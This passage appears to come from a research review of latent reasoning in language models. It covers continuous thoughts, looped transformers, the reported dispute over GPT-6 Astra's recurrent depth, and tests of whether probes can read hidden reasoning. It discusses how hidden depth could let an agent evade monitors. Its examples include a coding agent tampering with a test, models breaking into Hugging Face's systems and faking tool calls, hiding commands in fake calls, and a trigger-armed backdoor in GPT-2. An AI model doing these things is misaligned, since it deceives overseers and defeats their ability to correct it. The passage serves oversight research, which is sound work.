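| School maths, bare equations | 27 tokens | 61.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| School maths, a sentence per step | 70 tokens | 53.7% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| School maths, a model's own explanations | 174 tokens | 44.0% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Harder competition-style maths (MATH) | 350 tokens | 23.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |

On the hardest set, the better of the two vector methods was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning. A Qwen model did even worse, falling from about 53% to under 15%. Adding more vectors didn't help CODI, which scored 9.9% on MATH with 10 vectors and 7.9% with 20.

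The researchers traced the problem with C-MTP to the model's own mistakes. It would drop a sign or garble an equation, and every later step built on the error. Averaging lost little, because when the researchers supplied the correct reasoning in averaged form, the model answered nearly as well as one that had read it as text.

These results are weak evidence about large models. Yerram and colleagues used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and didn't train them with reinforcement learning, which is how developers get most of the benefit from long written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used Coconut and CODI on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is still small. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a method that trains continuous thoughts with reinforcement learning and does about as well as written reasoning on standard maths tests. The collapse on MATH may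 therefore be due as much to the training method as to the vectors.

### Will developers switch?

Rauno Arike collected the arguments about adoption in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. The most general argument in favour is that a model that can feed back vectors can still write text when that works better, so in the limit it should be able to do everything an ordinary model can, and more. The experiments above show that current methods are far from that limit.

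Training speed is a big obstacle. A transformer can process every position of a finished text in a single pass because all the tokens are already there, but it can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it. Coconut needs $n+1$ sequential passes to train on an example with $n$ vectors, which is manageable for six vectors and very slow for a thousand. Companies rarely let a training run exceed six months, so slower steps also mean fewer steps.

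This slowdown matters most in pre-training, which makes up a shrinking share of training compute. According to the post, companies once used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it, but the 2025 announcement of xAI's Grok 4 implied roughly equal amounts. Reinforcement learning already requires a model to generate its reasoning step by step, so using vectors slows it less.

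C-MTP avoids the problem by building its vectors from written text, so the model can again process a whole example at once. The researchers estimate that each training step takes about half as long as CODI's. But in use, the model still samples the tokens that go into each average, so every path from one pass to the next runs through ordinary tokens, and the hidden computation is no deeper than a single pass. A developer who adopted C-MTP would get shorter reasoning without the long hidden chains that worry overseers.

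Training data is another difficulty, because the internet holds an enormous amount of reasoning in words and none in a model's vectors. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut couldn't learn useful vectors from questions and answers alone, and Zou and colleagues have since argued that direct training must fail without a staged curriculum. The current vector methods that work mostly learn from written reasoning, and it isn't obvious how they would surpass it. A model also has to produce emails and code, so it would have to translate its reasoning in vectors back into text.

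Readable reasoning has commercial value too. Developers and customers use it to find out why a model misread an instruction, and companies use it to detect misuse. One commenter on Arike's post adds that a company could edit a chain of thought, for instance by inserting "I made a mistake", let the model continue, and train on whatever improves the answer. This would be much harder if the reasoning were in continuous vectors.

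Safety concerns do less to slow adoption. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods can offer similar insight. But Arike doubts that companies would give up a much more capable design for long. Redwood Research wants them to at least report regularly how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, with outside verification.

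The 2026 results make a near-term switch to Coconut-style vectors look less likely than the bandwidth argument implies. They are much weaker evidence about hidden depth in general, because a developer can keep the sampled tokens and still increase hidden depth by repeating layers, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra.

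## Repeating layers to take more hidden steps before each token

A developer can add hidden computation and still sample tokens as usual by using a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. This technique, also called recurrent depth, dates back to at least 2018. It drew little public attention until September 2026, when a news report that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra started a dispute about whether doing so was acceptable.

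### How a repeated block works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided a transformer into three parts. An entry block $P$ turns the tokens $x$ into vectors $e$. A repeated block $R$ updates a hidden state $s$, and an exit block $C$ turns the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. With $r$ passes through the repeated block:

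$$e = P(x)$$

$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, r$$

$$p = C(s_r)$$

The state starts as random noise. Each pass receives the previous pass's state and $e$, so the block always has access to the original input. Without $e$, the outcome would depend only on the starting noise. Every pass uses the same parameters, so extra passes add only computing steps.

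Suppose a 60-layer model has 20 entry layers, a 20-layer repeated block and 20 exit layers. If the block runs three times, each token goes through

$$20 + 3 \times 20 + 20 = 100 \text{ layers.}$$

At five large operations per layer, the longest hidden path grows from 300 operations to 500. If each pass keeps its own keys and values in the cache, the path stays at 500 however long the text gets. The third pass at one position can read what the third pass stored at earlier positions, but the first pass can't read it, and information can still return to the first layer only through a sampled token.

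The number of passes says little about depth unless one also knows the size of the block:

| Model | Layers stored | Passes through the repeated block | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues | 8 (4 of them repeated) | 32 | 132 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 (all repeated) | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 (all repeated) | 4 | 192 |
| The example above | 60 (20 repeated) | 3 | 100 |

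Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, describes the Nanbeige and Ouro designs in a September 2026 article. Nanbeige always makes two passes. Ouro, from ByteDance, has a learned gate that can select the output of an earlier pass, although the released code still runs all four. Users can choose how many passes Huginn makes, because its developers varied the number at random during training, with an average of about 32. Huginn can also stop as soon as another pass hardly changes its predicted probabilities. With that rule, it averaged 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths.

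### What the extra passes add

Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn with a model that had the same number of parameters and the same training data but ran its middle block only once. On the maths problems, both models could write out their working.

| Model | Training tokens | Hard science questions (ARC) | School maths (GSM8k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without repetition | 180 billion | 27.0% | 1.8% |
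| Huginn, 32 passes | 180 billion | 29.2% | 9.0% |
| Huginn, 1 pass | 180 billion | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 800 billion | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| Huginn, 1 pass | 800 billion | 24.1% | 0.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on the science questions. Huginn's maths score stayed at zero with one pass but nearly quadrupled with 32, so its maths ability depended entirely on the repetition. However, with 32 passes it ran 132 layers per token while its twin ran 8, so the comparison shows what looping adds to a model of fixed size but not whether looping is a good use of compute.

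A model also does not always use the depth it has. In the researchers' first attempt at training at this scale, the hidden states became nearly identical at every position. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so it predicted text equally well with one pass or 32. Only the third attempt produced a model that improved with more passes.

The passes seem to help with reasoning more than with memory. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which repeating layers barely changed the amount of stored information but improved performance on multi-step maths. Huginn also benefited from more passes when the prompt contained more worked examples. On the science questions, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes with no examples, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25 to 50. A coding agent that has already read the failing test likewise needs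 hidden steps, rather than more stored knowledge, to work out how to tamper with it.

There is less evidence on how far looping can go. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026) quotes an AI-written summary of the literature. According to the summary, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) ran four-layer stacks up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of layers run. At that rate, going from 24 layers to 48 would improve accuracy about as much as going from 4 to 8. Another team found that ordinary looped models got worse between three and six passes and collapsed at nine, though a stabilised version could train with 12. Larger models have tended to use fewer passes. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model in the summary at 20 billion parameters, uses two.

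Developers loop layers mainly for efficiency, and reports differ widely on how much it saves. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But running one block three times takes about as much arithmetic as running three different blocks once, though it clearly saves parameter memory. *SMELT* (September 2026), which Raschka also describes, makes a fairer comparison. It ran the middle half of the layers twice and used narrower vectors to keep compute per token, total parameters and cache size about the same. It estimates that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. That is enough to interest a company that spends heavily on training, but it comes from one extra pass and is not evidence that a hundred would be worthwhile.

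### Why a little more depth can matter

Merrill and Sabharwal also studied models whose depth grows slowly with the length of the input. They proved that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to follow any finite-state machine through $n$ steps, including the cup swaps that a model of fixed depth probably can't track at every length.

The method is to combine swaps in pairs. One round of layers works out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, and at other positions it does the same for swaps 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The next round combines those results in pairs. If each round takes a fixed number of layers, then

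$$10 \text{ rounds cover } 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ swaps, and } 20 \text{ rounds cover } 2^{20} \approx 1 \text{ million.}$$

Doubling the depth therefore squares the number of swaps a model can follow. A logarithmic number of written steps, by contrast, adds very little.

This works only because the model can combine swaps before it knows where the cups are. In many calculations, a step can't begin until the model has the result of the previous one, so doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps. We don't know which kind of problem a plan to evade an overseer resembles. A plan might involve comparing many options in parallel and then making a few decisions in order, in which case a modest increase in depth could help more than the layer count suggests.

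### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's article *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make less of the model's thinking visible. Hashim writes that the claim came from an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development and identified the technique as recurrent depth.

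OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded within hours but neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. He said the depth of the "computation graph" for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

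OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. Its chapter on monitorability covers tests under ordinary conditions, tests of whether the model can evade a monitor, and an outside evaluation by UK AISI. Raschka describes Astra as slightly less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the drop mostly associated with shorter and less informative reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI doesn't use other methods that examine the model's internals, though it is increasing its investment in alternatives.

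### The case that OpenAI crossed a line

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Both commented before Pachocki said anything about depth.

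His statement didn't settle the concern about precedent. Kahn reports that several experts he spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that OpenAI would make the technique normal and other companies would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, who heads the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. On this view, a company shouldn't give up any monitorability for performance, because a complete ban is easier to defend than a limit on how much is acceptable. This is a reasonable argument about norms, but it would apply equally to adding layers to an ordinary model, which companies had been free to do for years without anyone accusing them of crossing a line.

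Greenblatt gave a better reason to treat looped models differently, which is that a developer might be able to increase the number of passes with little or no further training. An ordinary 60-layer model always has 60 layers, but a looped model might run with a few passes today and many more tomorrow. Pachocki's statement would be true of a looped model while it ran with few passes. Arike adds that training a very deep ordinary model is slow and expensive from the start, whereas a company could do most of a looped model's training with few passes and raise the number at the end. If large numbers of passes turn out to be useful, someone is therefore much more likely to build a looped model with 10,000 hidden operations in a row than an ordinary one.

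Huginn shows that a model can use an adjustable number of passes, since it kept working at 64 although it had rarely trained with so many. But its developers had varied the number during training for this purpose. According to a summary that Arike quotes, another team found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number of passes used in training. A model trained with only three passes might gain nothing from a fourth.

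Critics have also questioned whether Pachocki's limit is low enough to mean much. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who had been asking complexity theorists about such arguments, said they agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds of layers a "fake bound". Under Fabien Roger's proposed test for text bottlenecks, a model could run through all of GPT-3's layers about 250 times before it needed to write a token, which suggests that this test, at least, is too lenient. The *Think Fast* trend described earlier also supports this criticism. If 1.3 times as many layers doubles what a model can do without writing, twice as many would multiply it by about six, though Arike, who worked on that research, expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

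Critics have a concrete example in a July 2026 attack, in which several of OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. The models had also faked tool calls, the records of what an agent asks other software to do. Greenblatt argues that models with much more hidden reasoning could have kept up a false account of the whole attack, for example by encoding each real command inside a harmless-looking fake one.

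This example changed Arike's estimate of how much hidden depth is dangerous. In a single pass, an agent only has to work out how to fake its tool calls, not plan a whole escape. It can then do the rest of its thinking where the monitor doesn't look. Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for this but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. Joey Yudelson roughly estimates, based on how models perform without written reasoning, that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

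### The case that depth is bounded and loops are not to blame

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out its reasoning to do long pieces of work. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll, who work on monitorability, soon made similar statements. Korbak and Balesni led the position paper that set out the argument from necessity, so they presumably understood what a misleading figure would mean.

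Looping itself may not make much difference either. The commenter thebes pointed out that a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs its layers once. Arike suspects the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because the repeated layers can't each learn something different. Arike guesses from Pachocki's statement that Astra makes three or four passes.

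Raschka doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning. Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, though it doesn't use fewer at every setting. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so it backtracks less. Among models of the previous generation, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna already used 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody took that as evidence of hidden reasoning in Sol. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops but attributes most of its improvement to better training and data. Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more layers and no loops.

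Raschka's comparison is convincing about the cause but less so about the consequences. Judging by OpenAI's earlier tests of small and large models, Sol may well have been somewhat harder to monitor than Luna. Shorter reasoning gives an overseer less evidence, whether repeated layers or better training shortened it.

The claim that the decline doesn't depend on architecture also needs qualifying. Pachocki was one of the senior researchers on OpenAI's November study, which counted some architectural changes among the causes of greater hidden ability. Monitorability would probably have declined without loops, but Astra's design may still have contributed.

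GPT-4 is also an odd baseline for judging the change from Sol to Astra. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't use a ratio to work out how many steps Astra can take. And as Redwood noted, GPT-4 may not be a good guide to the depth of the models just before Astra. Pachocki's statement makes it unlikely that Astra reasons mostly in neuralese, but it doesn't show that the change from Sol was small.

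### When passes share a cache

All of this assumes that each pass has its own cache. Separate caches take a lot of memory because the model stores new keys and values each time it runs a layer. In the 60-layer example, each token would need as much cache as in a 100-layer model. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that with too many passes, this makes many designs impractical where memory is limited.

Geiping and colleagues saved memory by having passes share storage slots. Each token has $k$ slots, and pass $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$. If $k$ is 16, the 17th pass overwrites what the first one stored. This didn't require retraining Huginn, which scored 5.86 on a chat benchmark with only four slots, compared with 5.63 for the standard version.

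Sharing can open a second route from late layers back to early ones. Suppose all three passes in the 60-layer example share one slot. When the model finishes a token, the slot holds what the third pass stored. The first pass at the next token reads it:

$$\text{pass 3, token } t \rightarrow \text{pass 1, token } t+1 \rightarrow \text{pass 3, token } t+1$$

Getting from the first pass back to the third takes two more runs through the 20-layer block. Every new token therefore lengthens the hidden path by 40 layers, and the path never goes through the sampled word:

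| Tokens written | Longest hidden path, separate caches | Longest hidden path, one shared slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 layers | 100 layers |
| 100 | 100 layers | 4,060 layers |
| 1,000 | 100 layers | 40,060 layers |

After about 500 tokens, the path would exceed Roger's limit of 100,000 operations. Rows of dots would add serial depth here, though they add none in an ordinary transformer. The coding agent could write a page of harmless remarks while the cache carried a separate line of reasoning from one token to the next. Limiting the passes per token to three would not prevent this.

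Another way to create such a route, besides sharing a cache, is to start each token from the last state of the previous token instead of from noise. Geiping and colleagues tried this, and it reduced the number of passes needed by one or two. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026), as Raschka describes it, mixed the previous token's final hidden state into the embedding of the newly sampled token. The paper's one-billion-parameter model wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems without losing accuracy, though the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions. In both designs the model still samples every token, so a reader of the output would see nothing unusual.

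A model doesn't necessarily use every path available to it. Huginn never trained with a shared cache, so it had no training in passing results along this path. Training a model to use the path would be slow, as training with continuous thoughts is, because the model can't process a token until it has finished the last pass at the previous one. Sharing the cache may also hurt performance. When the Nanbeige researchers shared the cache between their model's two passes, the cache halved in size, but the model did worse, and they released the version with separate caches.

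It is not publicly known whether Astra shares its cache. Arike writes that The Information likened Astra's design to the one by Geiping and colleagues, which can share its cache but doesn't have to. Arike assumes that Astra passes no more from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does.

Pachocki's statement rules out a shared cache of this kind only if he measured the longest path that avoids readable text over a whole response, because sharing would then have put Astra far beyond a factor of two. If he counted the layers that one token goes through, Astra could still share its cache. The first reading matches the published definitions of opaque serial depth, and researchers who helped to develop the safety argument backed him, so it seems more likely that Astra doesn't share its cache across passes in this way. But this conclusion depends on how outsiders interpret one sentence.

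### What OpenAI could disclose

Redwood's measure of opaque serial depth would remove the ambiguity, because it follows the longest hidden path wherever it goes. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula given earlier assigns 82 steps to each layer. Applying the same figure to each repeated layer gives roughly:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 ordinary layers | 4,920 |
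| A 20-layer block run three times, separate caches | 8,200 |
| The same, with one shared slot | 430 million |

A company could publish such a number without revealing much about how its model works. A figure in the millions would stand out against Redwood's maximum of 17,000 for open models. The company would also have to publish the figure for its previous model so that readers could judge the size of the change.

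To answer Greenblatt's questions, OpenAI would have to disclose more than Astra's current depth. Greenblatt asks whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth after a little fine-tuning, and whether the design makes it attractive to increase the depth greatly in the next training run. OpenAI could answer the first question by reporting how performance changes as the number of passes increases. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's hidden reasoning was a jump above the trend, and UK AISI's later tests, which showed a rise from 6 minutes to 40, suggest that it was. This makes the missing facts about the design more important, because they would help show whether the jump came from loops or from better pre-training.

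Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper in which Korbak and colleagues ask developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file this information with the AI Office, which oversees such models for the European Commission. Test results alone would not settle the argument about Astra, because monitorability can fall for several reasons. The AI Office would also need the model's opaque serial depth and a description of which passes can read which cache entries. Even then, a confidential filing would not inform other companies or outside researchers.

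Redwood wants outside verification, which should be easier here than for most safety claims because an inspector can work out the maximum depth from the model's code without interpreting its hidden states. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. To close the gaps in the Astra case, such a standard would have to limit the longest hidden path over a whole response, at the highest number of passes the model can use.

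## Whether latent reasoning is harder to monitor than text

A limit on hidden depth restricts how much a model can work out without writing it down, but it doesn't determine whether an overseer can read the unwritten part. If a tool could find a plan in a few vectors as reliably as a monitor finds it in text, losing the text would matter much less. Researchers have started to test this on small models that reason in continuous thoughts or by repeating layers. Some of their tools scored very well, but several could have scored about as well without reading the reasoning.

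### What an overseer loses without the text

If the developer replaces the coding agent's chain of thought with continuous thoughts, which are vectors, the sentence "I'll edit the test" appears nowhere, and the agent no longer has to put a long plan into words. Anyone can read a transcript or paste it into another model, but reading the vectors requires access to the model's internals and a tool fitted to that model.

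The overseer also loses an easy way to check what the reasoning means. Written words are the input to the next pass, so researchers can reword or delete a sentence and see whether the agent acts differently. The agent never receives a decoder's description of a vector, so editing that description doesn't affect the agent unless a second model turns it back into a vector, as the reconstructor in Anthropic's verbaliser study does.

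*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives an example using SIM-CoT, whose training includes a decoder that turns each vector into a written step. The model had to work out how many of 600 newspapers went to one district if two others got 198 and 209. The prompt suggested the correct answer, 193, and the model gave it, but the decoded reasoning included "198+100=278" and "216/3=72". We can't tell from the decoded text whether the model copied the hint without doing any useful reasoning in its vectors, or subtracted correctly and the decoder garbled the working.

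### What an overseer might gain

Latent reasoning gives an overseer fewer states to inspect. Describing every position of a 20,000-token chain with Anthropic's verbaliser would take about 10 million tokens, as calculated earlier, but describing six continuous thoughts would take about 3,000. This advantage shrinks on hard problems. At the ratio Coconut achieved on school maths, the 20,000 tokens would become about 6,700 vectors, which would take about 3.3 million tokens to describe.

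Each vector may also be easier to interpret on its own than a single word. A thought that takes a dozen tokens to write might fit in one vector, so a tool wouldn't have to piece it together from several positions. But a vector could also hold several superimposed thoughts, which would make it harder to interpret than a sentence.

A written chain may also contain a false reason that sounds convincing, while vectors have no fluent prose to mislead a reader. Training on outputs can change the written chain too, as described earlier. This spillover might affect continuous thoughts less because they look nothing like the final output, but that is a guess.

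### Detecting whether a hint changed the answer

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer immediately, to write out their reasoning, or to use continuous thoughts trained with either CODI or SIM-CoT.

Each model answered every question with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". The monitor saw only the run with the hint, and had to say whether the hint had changed the answer. If $\hat y_1$ is the answer with the hint and $\hat y_0$ the answer without it, the label is

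$$Y = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \hat y_1 = y_{\text{hint}} \ \text{ and }\ \hat y_0 \ne y_{\text{hint}}$$

and 0 otherwise. The hint was always correct. With a wrong hint, a monitor could have done well just by checking whether the answer matched it, since these models rarely produced the same wrong answer unprompted.

The original latent models handled hints badly. CODI's accuracy on school maths fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained all the models further to use hints, and saved versions that relied on them to different degrees. By the end of this training, every model got more than 93% of the maths problems right with a hint.

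They scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(Z_{\text{positive}} > Z_{\text{negative}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for questions like those used to train the monitors, and the one after it is for a different data set. (The first figure is the published second figure minus the published change.)

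| What the monitor uses | No reasoning | Written | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: question and visible output | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
| Maths: the same, plus logit-lens words | – | – | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Maths: hidden states at the answer | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Common sense: question and visible output | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
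| Common sense: the same, plus logit-lens words | – | – | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Common sense: hidden states at the answer | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.91 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

On maths, written reasoning helped with monitoring because hints often led to answers that contradicted the written working. For example, one chain worked out 80 and then gave the answer as 60. When a hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last written step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. The lens recovered most of this advantage for the latent models. SIM-CoT's own decoder was less useful, at 0.83, even though SIM-CoT's training ties each vector to a written step.

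On common-sense questions, the written reasoning usually supported whichever answer the model gave, so there were few contradictions to find. The model failed to mention its chosen option in only 26% of hint-driven cases and 7% of others. When the researchers created contradictions by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The lens and decoder mostly produced uninformative words, and the decoder often repeated a pattern that began with "People".

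Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. The scores support this for hints, but they are weaker evidence about reading latent reasoning. The model in the first column has no intermediate reasoning, yet probes on its hidden states did as well as or better than probes on the other models.

One likely cause is that the hint is always correct, so the positive cases are questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. A monitor could do well by judging which questions are too hard for a small model, without detecting any sign of the hint. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare each monitor with one that saw only the question, or use questions that the model gets wrong about equally often.

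The main probes also used the hidden states of the answer, not those of the reasoning. On maths problems, when the researchers restricted the tools to the reasoning, text monitors mostly did better than probes on written chains, while probes did better on latent ones. Scores on the common-sense questions were generally lower. An overseer could use a probe on the answer to block a harmful action just before it happens, but would learn little about how long the agent had been planning it.

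### Whether the vectors contain the working

A tool can't find reasoning in vectors that the model doesn't use. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) therefore began by cutting the latent reasoning short to see how much of it the models needed before their answers stopped changing. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama, each with six vectors. On logic puzzles, as in the earlier tests, the latent models almost never needed their vectors, while the models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On school maths, the two GPT-2 versions needed 54% and 69% of their vectors.

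In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether the vectors help by training one model that can answer directly, after written reasoning or after vectors. This is a fairer test than comparing a latent model with a separately trained one that answers directly, where only the latent model has learned from worked solutions. Their CODI model solved 36.7% of school maths problems directly, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with vectors. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same control on the logic puzzles, Coconut did no better with vectors than without them, and CODI's scores with and without vectors were within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

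They then looked for intermediate steps on school maths problems, where the vectors did matter. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The steps are 30, 40 and 70, and the lens showed these numbers in order across Coconut's vectors. The researchers automated this search by taking the lens's top ten tokens for each vector and checking whether these tokens together contained a complete known solution, with every number appearing before the step that used it.

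| | Solutions found |
|---|---|
| When the model answered correctly | 65–93% |
| When it answered wrongly | 24–36% |
| Solutions to other problems (best of five) | 2–8% |

The last row is the essential control. Ten tokens from each of several vectors give a long list of numbers, and school maths problems share many small numbers, so a loose search could find almost any solution. The low rate in that row rules this out. The first row includes numbers that appear in the question. Without those, its rate falls to 8–17% for three of the four models, which mostly stored the results of steps rather than the numbers that went into them.

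An overseer doesn't have the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe addressed this with a second method, which guesses the steps and tests them by changing the question. If the question is changed so that Carmen solves four crosswords instead of three, the vector that held 30 should now hold 40. They made three such changes for each step. On correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a full solution 93% of the time if one change had to work for each step, and 67% if all three did. Its success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower on wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower on the larger Coconut model. These are bad signs for oversight, since an overseer most needs to understand unexpected reasoning, in models much larger than either of these.

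Changing the question shows only that a vector follows the input. Cywinski and colleagues tested whether the answer also depends on the vector. In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, then each member recruits 2 more. The third vector held the first result, 8, and the fifth held the second, 16. When they replaced the fifth vector with an average from problems with a different second result, the model gave the answer that followed from the new number much more often than it did after a random replacement. It still usually didn't give that answer, because the original question remained in the prompt.

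Blurring the numbers in the prompt left the model almost unable to answer. Restoring its original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems worked equally well if they held the same intermediate results, and not at all if they held different ones. The vectors therefore carried results the model could use, but the model also did much of its computation while processing the question.

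Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that continuous thoughts are faithful encodings of the reasoning. In models of up to eight billion parameters, they found that a simple linear map could turn these vectors into close matches for the hidden states at the end of each written step. Applying the output matrix to a continuous thought also gave the right token from the written step 38% of the time.

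Their interventions don't fit that description well. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95%. The researchers stress that the transplanted vectors pushed the model towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, against 30.0% for text. But the push was tiny, and if the figure counts cases where that answer became more likely, random changes would produce about 50%. Apparently, the vectors resembled the written steps, but the model didn't depend on them much. The 95% result favours monitoring text, because the chain of thought at least strongly affects the answer.

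### Detecting a plan or detecting the prompt

Arithmetic is easy to score, but it isn't the kind of reasoning that needs monitoring. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested whether continuous thoughts could hold immoral reasoning while the output stayed harmless. The dataset had 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral action. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning.

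Ramjee trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, by Coconut's method, and added two invented trigger tokens to the prompts. An "arming" trigger went with immoral reasoning, but the model still had to choose the moral action unless a "release" trigger was also present. On 1,000 new situations, the trained model behaved as intended:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training examples | Moral actions |
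|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The model is difficult to monitor when a prompt contains only the arming trigger, because it then acts almost exactly as it does with no trigger. Ramjee trained linear probes to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested whether they could tell prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with none. Accuracy was 89.4% for a probe on the first vector and fell steadily with each later vector, to 58.3% at the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee infers that the model plans misbehaviour early and then suppresses it, so monitors should concentrate on the first vectors.

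A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detected only leftover traces of the arming trigger. In both pairs, the prompts it had to flag contained that trigger and the others didn't. Ramjee's design stops the probe from relying on the release trigger, but detecting traces of the arming trigger would be enough to pass the test. Those traces would probably be clearest in the first vector, right after the prompt, and fade later, which is the pattern Ramjee found.

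The model's behaviour doesn't settle this either, since it could have learned the rule "if both triggers are present, choose the immoral action" without any immoral reasoning in its vectors. A fairly easy control would be to add a third trigger that the model has learned to ignore and check whether a probe trained in the same way detects it just as well. A better test would be to copy the vectors from an armed run into a run with only the release trigger. If the model then chose the immoral action, the vectors would be carrying something like a plan.

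Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing*, a paper for a 2026 ICML workshop, shows how omitting a control of this kind can mislead. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters on a task where the input sometimes leaked information that the model could use to get the reward. Linear probes on the hidden states after every pass through the loop reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Without the control, these scores would look like proof that monitors can follow an exploit through a model's hidden reasoning.

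Fatima had planned two controls. One ran the probes on the model before reinforcement learning, when it hadn't yet learned the exploit. The other ran them on the input embeddings, before the first layer. Both also scored 1.0, and checking only whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes had detected the opportunity to cheat, and the loop added no information beyond what was already in the input.

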